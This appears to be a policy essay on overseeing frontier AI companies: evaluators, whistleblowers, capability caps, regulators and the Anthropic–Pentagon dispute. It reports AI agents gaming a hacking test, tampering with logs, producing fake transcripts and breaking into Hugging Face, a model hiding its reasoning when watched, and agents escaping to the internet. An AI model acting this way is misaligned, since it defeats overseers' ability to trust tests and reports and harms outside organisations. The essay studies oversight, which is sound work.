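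If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Someone with a complaint about a manager would probably give up then. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also objected that none of the four groups could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responded in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

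Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits OpenAI for voluntarily choosing credible partners, but concludes that it has not kept Altman's promise of employee-like access. The published terms support his conclusion, because they let evaluators speak only to approved staff about agreed questions, and employees don't normally face such limits.

Both companies also choose their evaluators. Before the October announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open in the negotiations. METR publicly proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on evaluators' access. An evaluator with a good reputation can evidently negotiate its terms, but only with a company that wants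 its approval.

None of the announced terms lets an evaluator halt a training run or a release. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its model Astra after testers told the company they could not determine whether it was safe. The testers had found that Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. In 2027 Transluce plans to study how OpenAI uses test results in release decisions, so the public may at least learn how much the results affect those decisions.

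### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is the best example so far of what outsiders can learn with a company's consent. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research for a total of six days. METR took no payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

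OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another while they took ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, but the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

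OpenAI first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder, but METR's investigators concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring software worked. Hiding the answers more carefully would therefore not prevent a repeat by agents that are after the scorer.

Seven percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were fake. An auditor who had received only a selection of transcripts by email might have believed the fake ones. People inside the company can compare a transcript with other evidence of what the agents did.

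OpenAI seems to have been fairly open about what the investigators saw. In a statement reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators said that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

But OpenAI defined the incident as running from July 7 to 13, and the investigators concentrated mostly on that week. The warning signs that OpenAI's staff had seen in May and June fell outside it. The investigation therefore explains the agents' behaviour much better than the company's. An overseer needs to know who heard about those signs and why the tests continued, but METR had no power to demand records that would answer these questions or to order OpenAI to change anything. California's attorney general now alleges that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that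 showed a loss of control.

Anthropic has also withheld records. After it disclosed several security incidents of its own in July, Congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked for the logs. He wrote to Amodei in September that the company had failed to release them and had not fully answered most of his questions. Casar had made his request by letter, without a subpoena, so Anthropic could decide how much to answer.

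### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI during the investigation. OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026.

Korbak says the only reason OpenAI gave him, orally and without details, was the way he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job, and he believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Wang's warning that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside groups "could be next".

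OpenAI's research leaders said a thorough investigation had found that three safety researchers, whom the company fired, had violated clear policies on sensitive information. They said the breach of trust went beyond what the three had described in their public letter. The leaders' statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, denies that the company has ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private and did not specify what information the three had allegedly mishandled.

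Outsiders can't settle this dispute without the evidence. Both accounts could be partly right, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce the rule more strictly against a critic. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, which counts against that prediction. However, the restrictions on Apollo's conversations with staff suggest OpenAI still wants to control what evaluators hear.

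In Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the three researchers say they fear the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement. That could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds, because employees who do not know which conversation led to a colleague's dismissal may avoid all such conversations.

### What the law protects

In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection from retaliation. They said broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

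California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, meets part of that request. It protects employees of frontier developers whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. To be protected when they report a concern, they need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

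SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. It doesn't list outside evaluators or journalists, so it would probably not protect a researcher who told METR more than the company allowed. An engineer outside the safety teams may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law covers reports of lawbreaking, but a company can build something dangerous without breaking any law. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

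### The Pacing the Frontier letter

Employees can also speak as a group. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 people at frontier AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The signatories wanted the means to slow down if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Willison (2026) later counted 1,324 signatories, including Ilya Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

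The letter is good evidence that worry about the pace of AI is common among the people building it, but weaker evidence that they would restrain their employers. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so their employees took little risk by signing. An Anthropic researcher did give up a job, resigning on September 9 over fears that the company was acting irresponsibly. The resignation helped bring the subject to wider public attention, but it also left the company with one fewer worried employee.

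### A limit on how capable AI may become

Competitors have the expertise to judge each other's models and a commercial reason to look for faults. But they cannot see what a rival has not released, and fear of that rival gives them a reason not to slow down. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

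On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards. The first test would be whether people can still monitor what the models do. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) also reports their statement that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future.

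They suggested measuring capability mainly by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Pachocki had made the case for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). It describes how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the word that actually comes next a probability of one in four every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called loss:

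loss = average of −ln(*p*), and perplexity = *e*^loss

Here *p* is the probability the model assigned to the correct word. A better model has a lower loss, so a limit on capability would be a minimum loss that developers promise not to go below.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which welcomed the disclosure of OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's. But loss describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks and can make it far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on a general capability index that Anthropic uses internally.

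| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A floor of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan also warned that companies could game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them toward more reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can teach agents to pursue high scores, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Among Anthropic's recent models, those with more pretraining scored lower for misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautioned that models increasingly recognise tests, which makes those scores harder to interpret.

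The first objection is strong enough to rule out perplexity as the only limit, but an imperfect limit can still slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity have improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If the same were true of closed models, which Ivanov calls far from certain, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a perplexity cap.

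Kaplan would combine several checks, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether those models can evade monitoring, embedded auditors, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one. This would be harder to game than a single number, but it would also give the companies more to argue about when deciding whether one of them had crossed a limit.

### Restraint or a cartel?

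Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how no company can slow down alone without falling behind its rivals. OpenAI said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. A pact would help because if every company had to stop at the same point, each would lose less ground by stopping.

Who benefits from a limit depends on its form. If one company is six months ahead and reaches a shared ceiling first, the others can catch up while it waits, whereas an equal speed limit for everyone would keep it in front. Either way, the members would choose the thresholds and required safeguards, and could choose ones that new competitors cannot afford. An agreement to hold back better products also resembles a cartel, and The Business Times reports doubt about whether competition authorities would allow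 it.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself, especially under a plan proposed by the company that is winning. Amodei's answer in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) is to put the rules into law. Altman and Brockman left governments no specific role. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's perplexity figures either, because the company calculates them on its internal code.

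Verification may be the hardest part. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* notes that the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground explosions because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Training a more powerful AI model is also hard to detect from outside, because the data centre looks much like one that is answering users' questions.

Anthropic's own slowdown has the same weakness. In November it said it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can see when training starts. The author still believes some delay took place, because Anthropic had mentioned one in its prospectus, where a false statement carries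 legal risk.

### Would these checks fail together?

| | Embedded evaluators | Employees | A pact among companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see what the company does? | Evaluators, within the agreed limits | Staff, mostly within their own work | Rivals, from what it publishes |
| Who can stop it? | The company | The company, unless many staff refuse to work | The company, unless the pact gives someone else that power |
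| Who can remove those in charge? | Nobody gains this power | Staff have no legal power to do so | Nobody gains this power |
| Who can change these rules? | The company, within its contracts | The company, within employment law | The members |

These three kinds of overseer depend on each other. Auditors rely partly on employees to know where to look, so a company that frightens its staff also weakens its auditors. A pact between rival companies would need auditors to confirm that members were keeping to it. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect the oversight of both companies.

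The checks also all depend on the companies' consent. A company that wanted to hide something could narrow an evaluator's contract, restrict what staff may discuss and stop publishing its figures, all within a week. Its reputation would suffer, and the accord and Altman's public promise make backing out more embarrassing. But a company close to a decisive advantage might accept the embarrassment.

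Some checks don't require the developer's consent. Anyone can test a model after its release, employees can make a legally protected report to the attorney general, and a court can make executives testify. Hugging Face did not need OpenAI's permission to investigate and disclose the attack on its own servers.

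## Can governments supply the missing check?

A government can investigate an AI company without the company's consent. Anthropic could choose how much to tell Congressman Casar because he had only written a letter. But OpenAI had a legal duty to respond when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served it with a subpoena on September 30, 2026.

A state can also bind every developer in its territory, so that none loses ground to a domestic rival by obeying, and it can punish those that disobey. If a company ignores its evaluators, they can complain in public or leave, but a court can fine the company or order it to stop. Officials can also misuse these powers, and a federal judge found that the US government did so in 2026.

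### What the authorities can do now

None of the authorities below has to approve a model before a company releases it.

| Authority | Main powers | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Demand information, evaluate models, fine developers | It can restrict a model's sale in the EU, but companies need no permission to release one |
| California's attorney general | Issue subpoenas and sue | It acts afterwards, unless a judge orders a halt |
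| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Issue subpoenas and act against unfair or deceptive business practices | It acts afterwards, unless a judge orders a halt |
| Other state attorneys general | Issue subpoenas and sue under consumer protection laws | They act afterwards, unless a judge orders a halt |

The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained its powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in sales could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

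In October the European Commission asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic about tests in which Claude had reached the internet and attacked three organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

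Both companies' incidents happened during internal testing, and the EU's AI Act exempts some research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment. If that argument fails, the EU might be able to do little about a model that only a company's staff use, though it could take a released model off its market.

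California's SB 53 makes large frontier developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not let it block a model's release. When Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, he relied on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the defendants are the company and the Foundation that is supposed to oversee it. His complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its tests poorly and misled the public about safety.

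The complaint also says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. No evaluator working under contract has produced a comparable figure.

Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would owe $400,000 together (80 × 2 × $2,500), a small sum for OpenAI. If it counted each customer OpenAI misled as a violation, a million customers would bring the total to $5 billion. Bonta also wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, and that order could cover tests of unreleased models.

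OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major laboratory has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic's incidents partly support this reply, but the reply does not address the charge that OpenAI misled the public.

California also has a financial interest in the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. This gives the state a reason to be lenient with both companies, which makes Bonta's decision to sue OpenAI notable.

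The other American inquiries mostly concern consumer protection. In June, 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI, and New York's subpoena asked for records on advertising, health data, children and the company's models (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). At least eight states have since sued over harm they say ChatGPT did to its users. The FTC confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News.

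Consumer laws work best against false promises. A company that openly calls its model dangerous and releases it anyway has not deceived anyone, though a court might still find its conduct unfair. These laws therefore give companies a reason to promise less, and they are an indirect way to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

### A licence to release

In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed a more direct power. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which in the United States need the approval of the Federal Aviation Administration. Under his plan:

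1. A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing.
2. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three dangers.
3. The government could block or reverse the release of a model whose risks it judged unacceptable.

The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

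Amodei had wanted governments to require little more than disclosure, because nobody knew which tests would matter. He had learned from Anthropic's own safety rules that unimportant requirements could take up 95% of the effort while serious risks went unlisted. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview showed how good AI had become at hacking. He expects governments to need even stronger powers if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

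The list of four dangers would protect companies as well as the public, since an official who disliked a chatbot's politics could not lawfully block it for that reason. But officials would still have to decide what counts as an unacceptable risk. Amodei says the law must guard against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, though he doesn't explain how. Private testers would also have to be independent of the developers, and the government could ensure this by assigning a tester to each model.

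### The administration says no

On September 13, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, a reporter asked President Trump whether AI needed stricter rules. Trump answered, "Whoever wins AI wins." The next day he said the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president with a high IQ, and Vice President JD Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a Trojan horse. The quotations come from a critical opinion piece in Common Dreams, which takes them from Associated Press reports.

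The race with China is a serious reason to worry about delay, but how serious depends on how long testing takes. Closed models have a lead of roughly four months over open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. A month of testing before each release would use up a quarter of that lead, and six months would use up all of it. A short test therefore fits the administration's own aim much better than a long one, particularly if it prevents an accident that would set American developers back further.

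The administration was more willing to act against a single company than to write rules for all AI developers. According to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis for Congress by Harris and Cho, the Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 12 and lifted them on June 30. By then the government had tried to cut Anthropic off from much of its business.

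### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a top-secret security clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a Defense Department agreement worth up to $200 million. These facts and most of those that follow come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

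In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic remove all its restrictions and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about citizens.

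These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and could not change or shut down a model once it was running on the department's systems.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Hegseth said he would otherwise designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of military systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat treated the company as essential to national security, even though the first treated it as a danger. Amodei replied publicly on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

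At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred companies that did business with the military from doing any with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on March 3. The next day his negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here".

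Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract. By May 1, according to Harris and Cho, the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in classified systems. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, some OpenAI and Google employees filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but in a personal capacity.

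### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures that month and ruled against most of them on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had punished it without giving it a fair chance to respond.

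The first law concerns sabotage by "an adversary", and Lin held that Anthropic did not fit that description. The law also gave Hegseth no power to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. It required him to consider milder measures first, and the record contained no sign that he had. The department remained free to choose a supplier other than Anthropic, but it could not use a false security finding to punish the company.

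The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one. The second law covers manipulation of a product by "any person", and the majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude whenever it trained the model to refuse tasks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but said the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

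In her dissent, quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her reading fits the purpose of the law better, because a saboteur hides what a product does, and Anthropic told its customer about the limits and argued over them for months. Under the majority's reading, a department could exclude almost any developer that trains its models to refuse something.

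Under the two rulings, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Other agencies may use Claude, and contractors may still deal with Anthropic in their other business. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the full court has overturned decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

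### How much can a company's refusal achieve?

Anthropic's refusal did not keep AI out of the Pentagon. A government that needs only one supplier can keep asking until a company agrees. If four companies each had an even chance of refusing a demand and decided independently, all four would refuse only one time in 16. A united refusal would be much stronger, but competitors gain by breaking it, and OpenAI's deal shows how quickly that can happen.

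Without the company's refusal, the public might never have learned that the department wanted a contract with no exception for mass surveillance. The refusal also led to a court ruling that limits how the government may treat the next company that turns it down.

Few companies could afford to do the same. Anthropic presented evidence that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and the government did not rebut it. A smaller supplier might have given in before a judge could intervene. Even for Anthropic, the outcome depended on a leader willing to take the risk. Goldblatt, in the abstract on LexBlog, explains the difference from OpenAI the same way.

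Seventeen former national security officials think the appeals court's decision will make refusals rarer. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they told the court that no company can keep its safety promises if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a designation. A company can still resist and sue, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government only had to win once to put Anthropic's customers at risk.

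### Should an unelected executive have a veto?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations, and said the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide the fate of the armed forces. He had a point, and it applies well beyond this dispute. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, who has said that nobody elected him. If the public should not have to rely on Amodei's judgement about releasing a model, it is awkward to rely on his judgement about war.

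Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) makes a narrower version of the case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but not that a supplier of essential military AI should keep control over lawful uses. A commander under attack cannot wait for a supplier's permission. The best evidence for this worry is Michael's account of a meeting in December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits.

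If that was Anthropic's offer, it was a bad one. But Anthropic could not have enforced it, because it had no access to the deployed model. Amodei had also offered to help the department move to another supplier, and several were available. A company that refuses to sell on certain terms is not vetoing an operation if its customer can carry it out with another company's product. The objection would be much stronger if one company's AI were so far ahead that no substitute existed, because its terms of sale would then determine what the military could do.

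The dispute was also about what the law should allow. The department promised to use Claude only lawfully, but Anthropic complained that surveillance law predates AI. A president has a better claim than a chief executive to decide how soldiers use their equipment. Congress has the best claim to decide how closely the government may watch its citizens, but it left the two of them to settle that by contract.

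### Dividing the power

In his June essay, Amodei accepts that neither governments nor companies can safely be trusted alone with AI, and he proposes limits on both. He would require autonomous weapons to respond to court orders and senior human commanders, perhaps with an off switch held by judges or a legal panel. He would ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use and stop agencies from buying bulk data about Americans to analyse. Anyone facing a government lawsuit or penalty would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's.

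With rules like these, a company would not have to defend the public through its terms of service. The weakness of such rules is that the government would have to pass limits on itself and obey them. A developer's power to refuse would still be useful as a second barrier, if it applied to uses announced in advance and not to individual operations.

An official who wants to buy a model should not have the power to block its release. In February the Defense Department was Anthropic's customer, was in a contract dispute with it, and could declare it a threat. A separate licensing agency would have less reason to confuse safety with a commercial dispute. It would publish the reasons for its decisions, and the developer could appeal to a court.

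Procedures alone would not be enough. The laws Hegseth used already required a written finding that milder measures would not work. He signed the finding four days after announcing his decision, yet one of the two courts still upheld the designation. That court had also declined to suspend the designation in April, citing an active military conflict. Judges tend to defer to the government on national security, so a licensing law would have to specify how closely they must examine a decision to block a model.

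Every additional veto also makes it more likely that a safe model will be blocked. If three bodies each had a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a safe model, and made their mistakes independently, together they would block about 27% of safe models (1 − 0.9³). Some of those models might help doctors or defend hospitals against hackers. A time limit would reduce the harm. For instance, the agency could be allowed to stop a release at once but required to justify the block to a judge within 30 days.

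Such an agency would still answer the four questions imperfectly. It could see test results, but the public would see only what it published. It could stop a release, though the courts could overrule it. The president might be able to dismiss its leaders, which could bring back the favouritism the agency was meant to prevent, and Congress could change its powers. Even so, a developer and a president would each need somebody else's agreement before using the most capable AI in a dangerous way. Nationalising the companies would remove that protection, because the same government would then build the models, judge their safety and decide how to use them.

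## Is transformative AI a public good?

Some people want public ownership of AI despite the danger of giving one government so much power. They often argue that transformative AI, which would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, is a public good. Economists define that term precisely, but politicians and campaigners usually use it to mean something that ought to serve everyone.

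### What passes the economic test

The economic definition of a public good goes back to Paul Samuelson's work in 1954. A public good is non-excludable, meaning it is impractical to keep people from using it, and non-rivalrous, meaning one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. A street light has both properties, because it shines on everyone who walks past, whether or not they paid for it. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes both properties as matters of degree and uses a standard grid of four types of goods, which the table below applies to AI.

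| | Others can be excluded | Others cannot be excluded |
|---|---|---|
| **One person's use leaves less for others** | Private good: time on an AI chip, a researcher's working hours | Common-pool resource: fish in the open sea |
| **One person's use leaves no less for others** | Club good: a model's unpublished weights | Public good: published research, safety from an AI catastrophe |

Access to a closed model is excludable and rivalrous, so it is not a public good. OpenAI can refuse a customer, and the US government briefly put export controls on two of Anthropic's models in June. Each answer uses computing power that could have served somebody else, so a company with too few chips has to limit use or raise prices.

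If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy the file without using it up, but running a large model still takes expensive chips. In a foreword to Stinckwich and colleagues' report, Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, writes that "open" describes a system's licence while "public good" describes who benefits from it. A UN-backed alliance keeps a registry of "digital public goods", which must have an open licence, serve the UN's development goals and avoid harm by design. The registry listed 241 at the start of 2026, but Marwala notes that no AI system had yet been formally recognised.

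Safety from an AI catastrophe is a public good. If better safeguards prevent an AI-designed pandemic, they protect people who never paid for them, and protecting one person leaves no less protection for the next. But AI safety is a public good only where it protects bystanders, since a company can sell a more reliable model to hospitals and refuse it to everyone else. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) therefore goes too far when it treats the safety of AI systems in general as a public good.

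*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) adds that knowledge from safety research often has both properties, although the computing, money and skilled staff the research needs have neither. Some safety research also makes models more capable, which gives countries a reason to keep it secret.

Markets tend to supply too little of a public good because people can benefit without paying. Suppose a piece of safety research costs $1 billion and would save each of five companies $600 million in expected losses. Together they would save $3 billion, but any company that paid alone would lose $400 million, so each waits for another to pay. If one of them expected to save $1.2 billion, it would fund the research alone and the others would benefit for free. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a powerful country might take on this role.

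The usual remedy is for a government to pay for the good or require others to, which it can do without owning the suppliers. Taxpayers fund national defence, a textbook public good, but private companies build most of the aircraft. The economic definition therefore supports publicly funding safety research and requiring companies to take precautions, but it doesn't determine who should own the models.

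### The political meaning

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio uses "public good" in its political sense in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), where he argues that societies must manage transformative AI as a global public good because its dangers cross borders. Public Knowledge's *2024 Public AI White Paper* (2024) calls for universal, affordable access to the AI capabilities that people need to take part in public life.

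Governments often provide things that are not public goods in the economic sense. A hospital bed can hold only one patient, but many countries treat access to one as a right. So a company's ability to lock people out of its models does not refute Bengio. But calling something a public good in the political sense assumes that the public should have a claim on it, and that assumption needs an argument.

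Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, a former International Monetary Fund economist, made such an argument in *The Business Times* in May 2026. According to *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026), a reply to their article, they proposed nationalising parts of the AI industry. In a DBS podcast episode about the article, *Kopi Time E178*, Baig also raised a weaker version, in which the public sector would hold a substantial part of the companies' equity.

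Their case rests on safety, the strategic importance of AI and a fair distribution of its gains. Others add that AI companies do not pay for the harm they may cause. These claims are easier to judge separately, because each supports a different kind of public right.

### Should people who bear the risk have a say?

Baig and Annett worry that advanced AI could disrupt banks and power grids or help someone design a lethal pathogen. Such a disaster could kill people who have never used a chatbot, so it seems unfair for a few executives to decide how much risk everyone else has to take.

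A society could not function if each person could veto every risk, because a single objector could ban driving. Instead, people elect a legislature that sets speed limits. The argument therefore supports a collective vote on how much danger is acceptable. People who would benefit from a model, such as patients waiting for a new drug, should also have a say.

Baig and Annett compare AI with nuclear weapons and central banks, which states control. Khanna replies that a state can fence off and guard uranium, whereas AI is code and know-how that has already spread to millions of laptops. Older and smaller models have spread this way, but the most capable ones still run in large data centres. Khanna concedes that the nuclear comparison partly fits frontier models, but says it does not fit the thousands of small companies that build applications on them.

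The comparisons with nuclear power and central banking support public control more than public ownership. Private companies own most American nuclear power stations and run them under federal licences. Commercial banks hold the stock of the twelve regional Federal Reserve Banks, but the president, with the Senate's consent, appoints the board that oversees them.

The larger difficulty is deciding who gets a vote. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so even if Congress controlled every American developer, about 96% of the people at risk would have no vote. The argument is strongest for an international body, which would be the hardest kind of oversight body to create.

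### What if companies do not pay for the harm?

An externality is a cost that a decision imposes on people who had no part in it. Suppose releasing a model would earn a company $10 billion but carry a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that costs the public $5 trillion. If the company is worth $1 trillion, it cannot lose more than that, however much harm it does.

Company's expected loss: 0.5% × $1 trillion = $5 billion

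Public's expected loss: 0.5% × $5 trillion = $25 billion

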